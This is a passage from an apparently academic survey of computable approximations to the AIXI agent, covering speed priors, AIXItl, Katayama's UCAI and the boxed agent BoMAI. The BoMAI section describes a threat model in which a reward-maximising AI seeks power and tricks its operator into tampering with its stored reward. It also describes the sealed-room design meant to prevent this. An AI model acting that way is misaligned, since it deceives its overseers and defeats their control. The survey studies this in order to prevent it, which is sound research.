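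More is known about variants of Kt. One variant, rKt, allows programs that toss coins, as long as they print x with probability at least 2/3. The survey reports Igor Oliveira's theorem that no randomised algorithm running in polynomial time, or even slightly longer, can distinguish strings with rKt of at most √n from strings with rKt of at least n − 1. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds for versions in which a program may also make guesses. These results concern a minimum over a string's programs, not the sum over all of them, so they don't narrow the gap for S_Kt.

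### Data that are easy to compute

The upper bounds for arbitrary strings allow for the smallest prior probability a string can have, but data from a fast program have a much larger one. If p prints the first n symbols in f(n) steps, S_Fast assigns them a probability of at least 2^(−2|p|)/f(n). FAST can then stop after about 2|p| + log₂ f(n) + log₂(1/ε) phases, which takes on the order of f(n) log n steps. The calculation does not require p or f as inputs, because the stopping rule ends the search as soon as the sum is large enough.

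A predictor also has to evaluate the continuation that doesn't occur, which p never prints. Filan and colleagues handle this by adding a short instruction to run p until it has printed n symbols, then print the chosen symbol and halt. Writing down n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, which lowers the guaranteed probability by a factor of about n⁴ under S_Fast and n² under S_Kt. For a sequence that takes n² steps to compute, the bound for S_Fast is therefore on the order of n⁶ log n steps.

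For S_Kt, the number of phases is proportional to 1/S_Kt(x) rather than to its logarithm. In the same example, the number of phases grows like n⁴, and the number of steps is exponential in n⁴. Filan and colleagues count this as exponential time, compared with doubly exponential time for arbitrary strings.

The polynomial bound for S_Fast is compatible with the exponential lower bound because the sequence that S_Fast fails to predict is itself hard to compute. The polynomial bound also includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, evaluating the first thousand symbols with ε = 0.1 would take about 10⁷⁰ steps. For a ten-bit program, it would take about 10¹⁵.

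### Sampling programs at random

S_Kt takes so long to compute because FAST runs every long program. Another method, also not in the paper, runs only a random selection. Coin flips supply the machine's program, and each run stops after at most T steps. A run scores 1/t if the machine finishes printing x at step t, and 0 if it hasn't printed x by step T. Since program p comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), the average score is S_Kt(x) minus the contribution of programs that take more than T steps, which is less than 1/T.

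Setting T = 2/(ε·S_Kt(x)) limits the error from this cut-off to at most half the permitted error. On the order of 1/(ε²·S_Kt(x)) runs keep the sampling error within the other half, with high probability. The program can find suitable values by increasing T and the number of runs until the estimate is large enough relative to the possible error.

Both numbers grow at most like 2ⁿ times a polynomial, so the total time grows roughly like 4ⁿ. For the ten-bit string above, about 10¹¹ steps are enough for 99% confidence, while FAST would need a 3,000-digit number of steps. On a polynomial-time sequence, 1/S_Kt(x) and the sampling time are both at most polynomial.

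The method has a small chance of giving a wrong estimate. It could be made deterministic if some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, an unproven assumption that the survey discusses. A generator could then stretch short seeds into bits that work as well as random ones, and a program could try every seed. S_Kt would then be computable in exponential time on all strings and in polynomial time on polynomial-time sequences, as S_Fast is.

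The table collects the results. The two rows on sampling and the exponential lower bound go beyond what Filan and colleagues prove.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction guarantee | Deterministic polynomial-time data | Also random data with probabilities estimable in polynomial time |
| Remainder after k phases | At most 2^(−k) | About 1/k |
| Time with FAST, any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
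| Time with FAST, polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Time with sampling, any string | Exponential | Exponential |
| Time with sampling, polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Lower bound for deterministic programs, worst case | Exponential | Exponential |

In the published results, the prior with the better prediction guarantee takes longer to compute. Filan and colleagues point out that S_Kt is not efficiently computable even on the data it predicts well. Sampling weakens this trade-off, but it helps least where S_Kt has its advantage. For example, a thousand tosses of a coin that shows 1 in 90% of tosses have an entropy of 469 bits, so S_Kt usually gives them a probability of about 2^(−469) or less, and sampling would need more than 10¹⁴⁰ runs.

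### Random data and cryptography

A result from cryptography makes it unlikely that a general method could predict typical random data without taking this long. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient program can recover an input from a typical output. Secure encryption depends on such functions, and most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) describes a problem that Impagliazzo and Levin called universal extrapolation. A polynomial-time machine receives random bits and prints a string. Given only the beginning of the string, the task is to sample a continuation with the right conditional probabilities, for every such machine. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that this is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist.

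According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), even when a universal distribution has a time limit fixed in advance, a program can efficiently compute its probabilities, roughly speaking, only if one-way functions don't exist. The paper's learning method uses approximate samples from the distribution instead of computing its probabilities.

The polynomial bound for S_Fast can include a very large constant factor. For example, once the key of an encrypted stream is fixed, a short program prints the stream quickly, so S_Fast is computable in polynomial time along it. But the program has to contain the key, and a random 128-bit key multiplies the time needed to compute S_Fast by about 2²⁵⁶.

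## Planning with a computable prior

If a speed prior replaces the universal mixture ξ, a program can follow an ε-optimal policy. An exactly optimal policy may still be uncomputable, because no program can recognise every tie between two actions. The resulting agent has guarantees only in environments that are quick to compute, and the known methods for calculating its next action are far too slow to use.

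### Schmidhuber's agent

Schmidhuber (2002) derived a computable strategy for predicting with his speed prior. A year later he used the same prior for an agent, the AIS model, which is AIXI with S_Fast in place of M. He stated that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the speed prior dominates the environment, meaning that the prior gives every history at least some constant fraction of the probability that the environment gives it. He later wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that the speed prior makes the universal approach computable, but he gave no proof there that a program can choose the agent's actions.

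The domination condition excludes every environment that is certain to continue forever. Such an environment gives all histories of n cycles a total probability of 1 for every n, whereas S_Fast gives them at most 2/n, so S_Fast cannot stay above any constant fraction of the environment's probability as n grows. The guarantee Filan and colleagues proved for S_Kt avoids this problem by letting the fraction shrink polynomially with n. However, their result is about sequences that nobody influences, so an agent needs a version of the prior that accounts for actions.

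### Actions as inputs

To extend S_Kt to an agent, we give each program the actions a₁…aₜ as a second input, as in the definition of ξ, and let it print only the percepts:

S(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p), with the sum over programs p that print e₁…eₜ when given a₁…aₜ.

Here t(p) is the number of steps that p takes to print these percepts. A program must finish printing each percept before it reads the next action, so that no percept can depend on a later action. For any fixed sequence of actions, the FAST procedure and its stopping rule work as before, so S is computable.

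Treating actions as inputs keeps the agent's own choices from counting as evidence about the world. They would count as evidence if the ordinary speed prior were applied to the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂… as a single sequence. Suppose two programs have equal weight. One describes a world that pays a reward of 1 in every cycle, together with an agent that spends money in 90% of cycles. The other describes a world that pays nothing, together with an agent that spends money in 10% of cycles. A decision to spend would raise the probability of the first world from 50% to 90%, so the agent would spend money to make that world more probable. If actions are inputs, no program predicts them, and the probability stays at 50% until a percept arrives. Leike and Hutter point out that an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts.

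With a speed prior, predicting the actions would also take too long. A program that predicts them has to reproduce the agent's planning, which takes at least exponential time with the known methods. The combined sequence would be slow to compute even in a very simple world, so the guarantee for S_Kt would not cover it. When the actions are inputs, a program only needs time to read them.

### A computable policy

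The following argument combines Leike and Hutter's results on planning with Filan and colleagues' results on computing the prior, but it appears in neither paper. It applies whenever the prior, the discount weights γₜ and the remaining weight Γₜ are computable and the prior gives every finite history a positive probability.

The prior has to be positive because the agent divides by the probability of its history. If that probability could be 0, the program might refine its estimate forever without determining whether the division is defined. A positive prior ensures that the program can continue until the remaining error is a small fraction of the estimate. S is positive because, for any list of percepts, some program contains the list and outputs it.

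Suppose the agent wants to know the value of an action to within δ. It can cut off the expectimax tree at the point where the remaining rewards carry at most δ/2 of the weight. The tree then contains finitely many histories, and the agent computes the prior probability of each to within a fraction δ/6 of its true value. A ratio of two such probabilities is wrong by a factor of at most

(1 + δ/6) / (1 − δ/6).

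Since no value exceeds 1, these errors change the value of the action by less than δ/2, so the total error is below δ.

The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, which is at most 2δ worse than the best one. If δ is small enough in each cycle, these losses add up to less than ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each choice may lose 0.01, so δ is 0.005. The agent has to look 57 cycles ahead and know each probability to within about 0.08%. These calculations all finish, so a program can follow the policy.

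The same argument fails for ξ because, unlike with a speed prior, a program cannot bound how far its estimate of ξ falls below the true value.

This difference also explains why the environment in Leike and Hutter's 1/9 proof is no longer a problem. In that environment, a named program runs between two percepts, and action β gives a reward only if the program halts. Suppose the environment has taken 1,000 steps so far. If the named program needs another billion, the environment's weight under S falls by a factor of about a million before the next percept. An agent that gives up after a billion steps therefore loses at most about a millionth of the value. It may reject β even if β would have given a reward of 1 forever, but this possibility is too unlikely under the agent's own prior to matter.

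### Ties between actions

By Leike and Hutter's general theorem on ties, if the value function is computable, there is an exactly optimal policy in Δ2, which means the policy is limit computable. Replacing the universal prior with one that makes the value function computable therefore lowers exactly optimal AIXI from Δ3 to Δ2.

For some universal machines, no program can do better. The proof, which is not from their paper, reuses the environment in which program number n determines whether α or β earns a reward. We can build a universal machine on which this environment has its own program and every other program has a twin that runs for the same time and behaves identically, except that it swaps α and β in this one decision. Under S, each pair of twins together contributes equally to both actions, so the preference between α and β depends entirely on program n. If n halts with output 0,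 α is better, and if it halts with output 1, β is better. If it never halts, the two actions tie. If a program always chose an optimal action, we could again use it to build a program n that outputs 1 when the choice is α and 0 when it is β, so the choice would not be optimal.

A small loss hardly matters for a practical agent, and accepting one makes AIXI computable under a speed prior, though not under the universal prior ξ.

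### An agent that expects to end

Speed priors have a side effect on planning that Filan and colleagues, who consider only prediction, do not discuss. Suppose a program p needs c steps per cycle. After n cycles, its weight is 2^(−|p|)/(cn). If we look m cycles further ahead, its weight is 2^(−|p|)/(c(n + m)). The fraction that remains is

n / (n + m).

Under the recursive definition of value, the agent acts as if this fraction were its chance of surviving the next m cycles. An agent that is 10 cycles old and looks 10 cycles ahead acts as if it had a 50% chance of surviving them. At an age of 1,000 cycles, with the same look-ahead, it acts as if the chance were 99%. If p takes time proportional to n² instead of n, these chances become their squares, 25% and 98%.

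Schmidhuber treated the same effect as a prediction about how long the universe will last, but an agent's designer may not want the agent to base its plans on that prediction.

The agent's preferences can change just because it gets older. Suppose it has a long fixed lifetime and no other discounting, and it can choose between a reward of 0.6 in the next cycle and a reward of 1 after ten cycles. At age 10, the early reward is worth 0.6 × 10/11 ≈ 0.55 and the later one 10/20 = 0.5, so the agent takes the early one. At age 1,000, they are worth about 0.60 and 0.99, so it waits for the later one.

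Such an agent also avoids futures that are hard to simulate. Suppose a program has used 10 steps so far, and that it needs one step per cycle after action α but 100 after action β. Ten cycles later, its weight has fallen to 10/20 = 0.5 of its present value after α and to 10/1,010 ≈ 0.0099 after β. The agent therefore prefers a reward of 0.02 after α to a reward of 1 after β. A robot might choose an empty room over a busy street only because the room takes less computation to simulate.

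We can remove both effects by normalising the prior, as M_norm does for M:

S_norm(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = S_norm(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁) × S(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / Σ over e of S(e₁…eₜ₋₁e ‖ a₁…aₜ)

If a single program has nearly all the weight, its next percept now has a probability close to 1, however long the program takes to output it. The sum is finite and positive, so S_norm is computable, whereas the normalised version of M is only limit computable. S_norm is also a measure, so the agent that plans with it is an instance of AIMU with S_norm as the known environment. Leike and Hutter's theorem on AIMU therefore gives a computable ε-optimal policy.

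Normalisation doesn't remove the preference for fast programs. Suppose two programs have equal weight and have each used 10 steps. To print the next percept, one needs 1 more step and the other needs 10 more. If they predict different percepts, S_norm gives the slower program's prediction a probability of 35%. Speed priors are designed to have this preference, which affects only how the agent chooses between explanations.

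### The environment that used to refute the agent

Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is incomputable depends on the fixed weight that the universal prior ξ assigns to μ, the environment that gives rewards only after the agent has deviated from its computable policy π.

Under a speed prior, the weight of μ falls as its program takes more steps. To decide whether the agent has deviated, the program has to calculate what π would have done, which takes as long as the agent's planning. Suppose the planning takes 4ⁿ steps by cycle n, while a rival program that only prints rewards of 0 takes 10n. After 50 cycles, the program for μ has taken at least 10³⁰ steps and the rival has taken 500. If the two programs have the same length, the rival's weight is more than 10²⁷ times greater. The agent therefore expects almost no reward from deviating, and the contradiction disappears.

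The agent still does badly in μ, where it follows π and receives a reward of 0 forever, although it could receive 1 in every cycle. Its policy is optimal, or nearly so, only under a prior that assigns μ an extremely low probability. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, every computable policy fails in some environment of this kind. At best, the environments in which the agent fails are as slow to compute as the agent itself.

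### What the agent can learn

The guarantee for S_Kt carries over to environments that respond to actions. If the machine that turns coin flips into data in the proof for sequences also reads the actions, the same construction shows that

S(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) ≥ μ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) / (a polynomial in n)

for every environment μ whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. The relative entropy D between μ and the prior then grows no faster than log n. This holds whatever policy chooses the actions, even one that takes exponential time, because the machine doesn't have to compute them. Normalising the prior can only lower D, since it never reduces the probability of a history.

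As with sequence prediction, this guarantee is weaker than the universal prior's, because the errors may never stop. For example, a predictor that is completely wrong in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has a total error that grows only like log n.

The bound on D also limits how wrong the agent can be about the value of its own policy. In cycle t + k, a wrong prediction affects only the rewards from then on, which carry a fraction γᵏ of the weight. By a standard inequality between relative entropy and differences in probability, the average error in value over n cycles is at most about

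(1/(1 − γ)) × √(D/(2n)).

If D is 50 after a million cycles and γ = 0.9, the bound is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. The bound requires a fixed γ. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, errors in the distant future are discounted too little for the bound to hold.

None of this covers actions the agent doesn't take. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns the value of its own actions but generally not the value of the alternatives. The paper also finds that planning with any universal prior leads to too little exploration, and that the bias in AIXI's prior can last indefinitely. A speed prior doesn't fix this, because a wrong belief about an untried action may be quick to compute.

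Adapting the bad universal priors to S shows this. Given a universal machine U, we can construct another that treats the first bits of its program as an instruction. After a 0, it runs the rest of the program as U would until the agent does anything other than stay idle, and from then on it prints rewards of 0. After nine 1s and a 0, it always runs the rest as U would. The zero-reward version of each program therefore starts with 512 times the weight of the unmodified version. If we make both versions equally fast, they print the same percepts in the same time while the agent stays idle, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. The agent then values acting at no more than 1/513, or about 0.002. If it values staying idle at more than that, it stays idle forever, even though its prior is computable and still includes every computable environment.

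### The cost of one decision

The time for a single decision depends mostly on the prior. The example with two actions, two possible percepts and a look-ahead of 57 cycles has 2⁵⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ action sequences. One run of FAST can evaluate every percept sequence for one action sequence. The following figures are for the agent's first decision and ignore polynomial factors.

| Prior and method | Steps for one action sequence | Steps for the decision |
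|---|---|---|
| S_Fast with FAST | About 10⁴⁰ | About 10⁵⁷ |
| S_Kt with sampling | About 10⁴⁴ | About 10⁶¹ |
| S_Kt with FAST | A number with about 5 × 10¹⁹ digits | The same number with 17 more digits |

For S_Kt with FAST, the planning tree makes practically no difference.

These figures are for the worst case. Suppose instead that the environment is deterministic and that a program p prints its percepts in polynomial time. A short addition to p can then stop it after n cycles and print any chosen continuation of up to 57 percepts. This extends a construction that Filan and colleagues use for a single symbol. The probability of every history in the tree therefore falls only polynomially with the agent's age, so the time per decision under S_Fast grows only polynomially. That time is still enormous from the start, because the agent has to consider continuations that no short program would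 produce.

### A prior that penalises memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a penalty on resources for a different purpose. A very capable agent that maximises reward could gain most by taking control of the process that provides the reward, which gives it a reason to seek power over people. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is meant to have no such reason. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. It acts in episodes of m steps and plans only for the current episode's reward. Opening the door first ends the episode and sets its remaining rewards to 0. Anything BoMAI causes in the outside world therefore happens too late to affect the rewards it is planning for.

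BoMAI has to learn from experience what determines its reward, and its experience may not show which explanation is correct. In one model of the world, the reward is the number that the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change later. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI plans with the second model, it may try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that alters the stored number.

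Cohen and colleagues designed a prior that favours the harmless model. Each model is a Turing machine with ℓ cells of working memory during an episode. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory for updating the outside world but cannot output percepts. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, for some β between 0 and 1. A model in which actions affect the reward through the outside world has to keep track of that world during the episode, and Cohen and colleagues assume that this takes more memory than the true model needs. In support, they report that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard. This makes the general idea plausible but does not test it for models of the real world.

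Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models tends to 1 as β tends to 0. The proof combines all models that use more memory than the true one into a single rival. For any number c, there is at most a 1/c chance that the rival infinitely often assigns the data more than c times the probability that the true model does. If β is small enough, the rival's prior weight is less than 1/c of the true model's, so the chance that its posterior weight exceeds the true model's infinitely often is also at most 1/c.

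The required β may be extremely small. Suppose the true model has a weight of 2^(−1000) before the memory penalty. To keep the risk below 1%, this bound requires β to be less than about 2^(−1007) (this figure is not in the paper). A model then needs about 1,007 more bits of evidence for each additional memory cell it uses, so BoMAI may plan with crude models for a very long time before it switches to an accurate one. The bound may be stricter than necessary, but a severe penalty always slows learning.

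BoMAI also plans with its single most probable model, whereas AIXI averages over all of its models. Unlike AIXI, it explores by letting a human mentor choose the actions in some episodes. The probability of this is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from watching, and it tends to 0. BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's. The speed-prior agent has no such guarantee relative to a policy other than its own.

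The memory penalty doesn't shrink a model's weight as the history gets longer, so it doesn't make BoMAI expect to end. But it also doesn't make the prior computable, because a model may compute for any length of time between episodes. If it never starts the next episode, its remaining percepts are by definition empty observations with reward 0. A program that could always determine whether this will happen would solve the halting problem. A speed prior avoids this by penalising total running time.

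Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI as "not remotely tractable" and offer it as a precise design that later, practical systems might imitate. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) compares it in this respect to minimax search. It also acknowledges that there are only informal arguments about how BoMAI behaves before its models become harmless.

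## Limiting program length and running time: AIXItl

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) introduced AIXItl, a computable agent. A speed prior makes AIXI's planning computable by changing the agent's beliefs, whereas AIXItl keeps the universal mixture ξ as its standard and limits the candidate programs that can choose its actions. Each program may be at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle.

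### Limiting policies and not environments

One could also limit AIXI by averaging only over environments that have a program of at most l bits and take at most t steps to calculate a probability. Hutter considered this first. Such a mixture is computable, and an agent can plan with it by expectimax. If there are A actions and E percepts and the agent looks h cycles ahead, a decision takes on the order of

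(A × E)^h × 2^l × t steps.

This is 2^l times as long as the same search takes in a known environment. Hutter rejected this agent because it is only guaranteed to be at least as good as other brute-force planners. In chess, it would be at least as good as any program that searches every line of play within a given time, but such a program plays very badly. The agents that plan with a speed prior have the same weakness.

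Hutter therefore limited the policies and left the environments unlimited, so ξ still includes all the environments that AIXI considers. A policy program may choose its actions by any method and store intermediate results from one cycle to the next. Later descriptions sometimes confuse limiting the policies with limiting the environments. For example, the survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes AIXItl as considering only environment models up to length l.

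If enough monkeys type at random, one of them will eventually type an intelligent program, but someone still has to find it. In his course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter calls it cheating to pick the right monkey by hand. The person who picks would be supplying the intelligence, so AIXItl needs an automatic way to select a program.

### How AIXItl selects a program

In every cycle, each candidate program p outputs an action and a number w, which is its claim about the reward it can still collect. Hutter measures the true value of p by

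The value V(p) of a program p is a weighted sum of the rewards p would still collect in each environment program q that reproduces the history so far. Each q has weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits, so shorter environment programs count more.

The reward counts up to a fixed horizon. A program is valid if its claim w is at most V(p) after every possible history. AIXItl then works as follows:

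1. Go through all strings of l_P bits and check whether each one is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program is valid. Keep the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the current history for up to t steps. If a program doesn't finish, set its claim to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept and return to step 3.

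The first two steps happen only once, before the agent starts to act. The history in step 3 includes the actions that AIXItl actually took, which another program may have chosen.

Without the proofs, a program of a few bits that always makes the highest possible claim and does nothing useful would win every cycle. Testing the programs by experience wouldn't solve this, because the agent has only one history and can't go back to see what another program would have earned.

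No program can compute V(p), but validity only requires a lower bound on it. Suppose p finds two environment programs, 20 and 22 bits long, that reproduce the history so far. It simulates its own future in both and collects a reward of 8 in the first and 4 in the second. Its value is then at least

8 × 2^(−20) + 4 × 2^(−22) = 9 × 2^(−20).

Since rewards are never negative, the environments that p hasn't examined can only add to this sum. With more time, p can find more environments and raise its claim towards V(p).

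The usual definition of value also divides by the probability of the history. Hutter leaves out the division because the divisor is the same for all programs and doesn't change their ranking. Dividing would also prevent a program from approaching V(p) from below.

A program can also include its own check, which calculates a lower bound in each cycle as above and outputs a claim of 0 if it doesn't find one in time. A proof that such a program is valid only has to cover how the check works, so the proof can be fairly short even if the rest of the program is complicated.

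### What the agent is guaranteed to match

AIXItl always acts on the highest claim. After every history, this claim is at least as high as that of any program that meets all three limits: a length of at most l bits, a running time of at most t steps per cycle, and a proof of validity of at most l_P bits. Hutter calls an agent with this property "effectively more or equally intelligent" than those programs. This holds even if nobody knows the programs in advance.

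Hutter wanted an agent that also runs in t steps per cycle, but he suspects that none exists. He compares this to the fact that no universal measure belongs to the class of measures computable in a given time.

The guarantee is about claims, which can differ from the reward the agent receives. In the following example, which is not Hutter's, the values omit their common weight. In cycle 1, programs A and B make valid claims of 10 and 2. AIXItl takes A's action, which begins a long attack in a chess game. In cycle 2, A doesn't finish its calculation and its claim drops to 0, while B has a claim of 1. B takes over and abandons the attack, and AIXItl receives a reward of 1. A would have received 10 on its own. The theorem still holds, because AIXItl's claim was never lower than A's.

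Hutter notes that a program must be able to continue a strategy that another program started, and that taking over someone else's chess game is difficult. He expects little trouble when a task consists of separate episodes, since AIXItl can then switch programs between them. In the example, A could also have kept control by storing its plan and the part of the lower bound that still applied.

### The cost for programs of 100 bits

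Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, because there are about 2^l programs of up to l bits. Suppose t is a million steps and a supercomputer performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

| Program length l | Number of programs | Steps per cycle | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁶ | 10¹² | A microsecond |
| 60 bits | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 10³⁶ | 40 billion years |

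A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, far too little for a useful chess program. A one-megabyte program has eight million bits, and 2^8,000,000 has about 2.4 million digits. These figures assume that every program passes the proof test. If fewer pass, each cycle takes proportionally less time.

The search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps. A proof has to state which program it is about, so l_P is normally much larger than l. If l = 100 and l_P = 1,000, the search takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps, as many as the agent takes in about 10²⁷¹ cycles of acting. Hutter concedes that this limits the practical significance of the per-cycle bound. AIXItl is still a short program, since it consists of a fixed procedure and the three numbers l, t and l_P.

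Lowering t may not reduce the agent's computation, because a faster program is often longer. Hutter discusses decrypting messages encrypted with a public key. A short program can do this by finding the key's two prime factors, but this takes an extremely long time. A program that already contains one of the factors is fast, but for a 2,048-bit key that factor alone is about 1,000 bits long, which would put 2^l near 10³⁰⁰. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes the general point that producing an output with less work can require a much longer description.

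### Good programs that fail the test

AIXItl ignores a valid program if the formal system can't prove its validity, or can prove it only with a proof longer than l_P bits, however well the program would have done. *Goedel Machines* describes a similar limit for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is useful. The machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

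A program can also pass the test but never win, because it may choose good actions quickly but need far more than t steps to justify a high claim. Hutter doubts that finding a good action and justifying it are completely separate above a certain level of complexity, but admits that the justification may not translate into an estimate of V(p). A chess network that Sunehag mentions is a reason to take this problem seriously. The network learned from a chess engine's evaluations of moves and plays strongly without searching, but its training provides no proven lower bound on future reward under ξ.

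Leike shows that for some universal machines no program passes. He uses a program that lists everything provable in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, and halts if it finds a contradiction. He modifies a universal machine so that, in cycle k, it first runs this program for k steps. If the program halts, the machine outputs a claimed value of 2, which is too high because no value exceeds 1. Otherwise, it runs the policy program as usual.

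If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the contradiction never turns up, and the modified machine always gives the same output as the original. But a proof that even one program on this machine is valid would also prove that no contradiction exists. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. AIXItl is therefore left with no programs, not even one whose claim is always 0, whatever the values of l, t and l_P.

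Leike calls this the Gödel prior, although ξ doesn't change, because the two machines compute the same function. Nobody would choose such a machine in practice, but the result shows that AIXItl depends on a formal system as well as a universal machine, and Leike describes this as another point of failure.

### Does AIXItl approach AIXI?

Hutter expects AIXItl to behave like AIXI "in some sense" as all three limits grow. Leike says that AIXItl does not converge to AIXI, and his modified machine is a counterexample. But a simple argument, found in neither work, supports Hutter when the machine is ordinary and the lifetime is fixed.

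For any history, an optimal plan for the remaining cycles is a finite table, so some program can contain it. That program can also output a number slightly below the plan's value as its claim after that history, and 0 after any other. A finite calculation confirms that the claim is low enough, so the formal system can prove that the program is valid. Once the limits are large enough to include this program, the winning claim must be at least as high. The winning program is also valid, so its value is close to the optimum. A fixed lifetime has only finitely many histories, so some limits are large enough for all of them, and we can make the total loss as small as we like.

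Leike considers AIXItl "needlessly complicated". Since ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, one can run the program that approximates it for a fixed time and take its latest choice. This requires no proof search, and the choice approaches ε-optimality as the time limit grows. But at any given time limit, this method has no performance guarantee relative to every program of length l, and Hutter constructed AIXItl to provide such a guarantee.

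### Hutter's assessment

Hutter thinks AIXItl can be implemented directly only in toy environments, if at all. He regards the way it selects programs as the new contribution, since running all short programs for a limited time was already a familiar idea. He also compares the method to human thinking, in which a person estimates the consequences of several possible reactions and chooses the best. AIXItl differs by proving its estimates rigorously and finding the proofs by blind search. In his view, this makes it slower than human thinking but no worse in the quality of its actions.

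Hutter acknowledges that he may seem only to have moved the problem of AI to a different level, but he considers reducing it to questions of computation to be progress. That is fair as far as the theory goes, but how to remove the factor 2^l remains an open question. Hutter expects this to be very difficult without giving up universality.

He does offer a theoretical way to avoid a factor of this kind. His fastest algorithm, which Leike calls Hutter search, takes any precisely specified function and looks for faster programs that provably compute it. It spends 10% of its time searching for proofs, 10% calculating time bounds for the programs it has found, and 80% running the program with the best bound so far. Hutter shows that its running time on an input x is at most

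5 × t(x) + d × (the time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time bound of any such program. The constants c and d depend on that program but not on x. The program's length no longer multiplies its running time, but c is on the order of 40 × 2^(n+1) × n² for a proof of n bits. If n = 1,000, this is about 10³⁰⁹ steps. The algorithm pays most of this cost only once, but no computer could ever finish paying it.

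### Katayama's terminating languages

Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes the limits on length and time by changing the language in which the agent describes environments. Some programming languages, such as typed lambda calculi, guarantee that every program halts by restricting repetition. For example, a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input, so the calls must eventually end. Katayama's agent UAI (Unlimited AI) is AIXI with environment programs written in such a language.

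The agent can now check whether any environment program reproduces the history by running it on the agent's past actions, because the program always produces its next percept. There are still infinitely many programs, but the agent knows how much weight it has not yet counted. If programs of up to 100 bits have 99.9% of the total weight, the longer ones together can change an action's value by at most 0.1% of the highest possible total reward. (Like Hutter, Katayama doesn't divide by the probability of the history.) The agent can therefore compute the value of each action to any precision for any finite look-ahead.

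Katayama represents these values as endless streams of digits that the agent calculates only as it needs them. With ordinary binary digits, the calculation can get stuck. For example, 1/3 is 0.010101… and 1/6 is 0.001010…, and they add up to 1/2, which is both 0.0111… and 0.1000…. A program that reads the two numbers digit by digit can never determine whether the first digit of the sum should be 0 or 1, because later digits could still put the sum below or above 1/2. Katayama therefore also allows the digit −1, so the program can write 1 immediately and correct it with a −1 later if necessary.

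Ties remain a problem, as they do for a speed prior. Katayama points out that Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, also compares real-valued estimates, and people consider it computable because they calculate those estimates only to some precision. He also gives an exact solution called UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), which lowers each program's weight by a random fraction of at most 2^(−64), or less than one part in 10¹⁹.

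The random weights break ties because, for every action b, there is an environment program that reproduces the history so far and then gives the highest reward forever if the next action is b, and the lowest reward forever otherwise. This program's random weight adds more to the value of b than to the value of any other action, so two actions have exactly equal values with probability 0. UCAI therefore finds the best action with probability 1, provided that it has a source of truly random bits.

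"More powerful" refers to the environments the agent can represent. A typed lambda calculus can simulate a Turing machine with any given time limit, and UCAI sets no limit on program length, so its environments include all those with a program of at most l bits that runs for at most t steps. Katayama, like the 2022 survey, takes these to be the environments of AIXItl, but they belong to the bounded mixture that Hutter rejected. AIXItl evaluates its policies using ξ, which includes more environments than UCAI does. UCAI's advantages over AIXItl are that it can calculate values to any precision and doesn't have to search for proofs.

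UCAI can't represent environments that need a more general computation between two percepts. One example is the environment in Leike and Hutter's 1/9 proof, which runs an arbitrary program before it produces the next percept. Another is any environment that contains a copy of UCAI, because UCAI has to run all programs of a language in which every program halts. Such a language can't express a program that does this, by the same kind of diagonal argument that defeats computable versions of AIXI.

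Katayama accepts this loss because he thinks it unreasonable to expect the world to complete an unlimited computation in a single cycle. The world can still contain a computer that never halts, as long as the computer performs only a limited number of steps per cycle. This argument is convincing for physical processes, but not for other agents as capable as UCAI.

UCAI is no more practical than AIXItl. Unlike a speed prior, it doesn't penalise slow programs, so the agent may have to wait for an extremely slow one before it can decide. If there is a deadline, Katayama suggests choosing at random among the actions that look best from the digits calculated so far. He argues that UCAI would have an advantage over AIXItl because it can skip long programs when the short ones determine the best action. He says the time saved is unpredictable and doesn't estimate it. *Approaches to Artificial General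 Intelligence* concludes that UCAI may be stronger than AIXItl but has the same problem with computation time.

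## Approximations that have been built or trained

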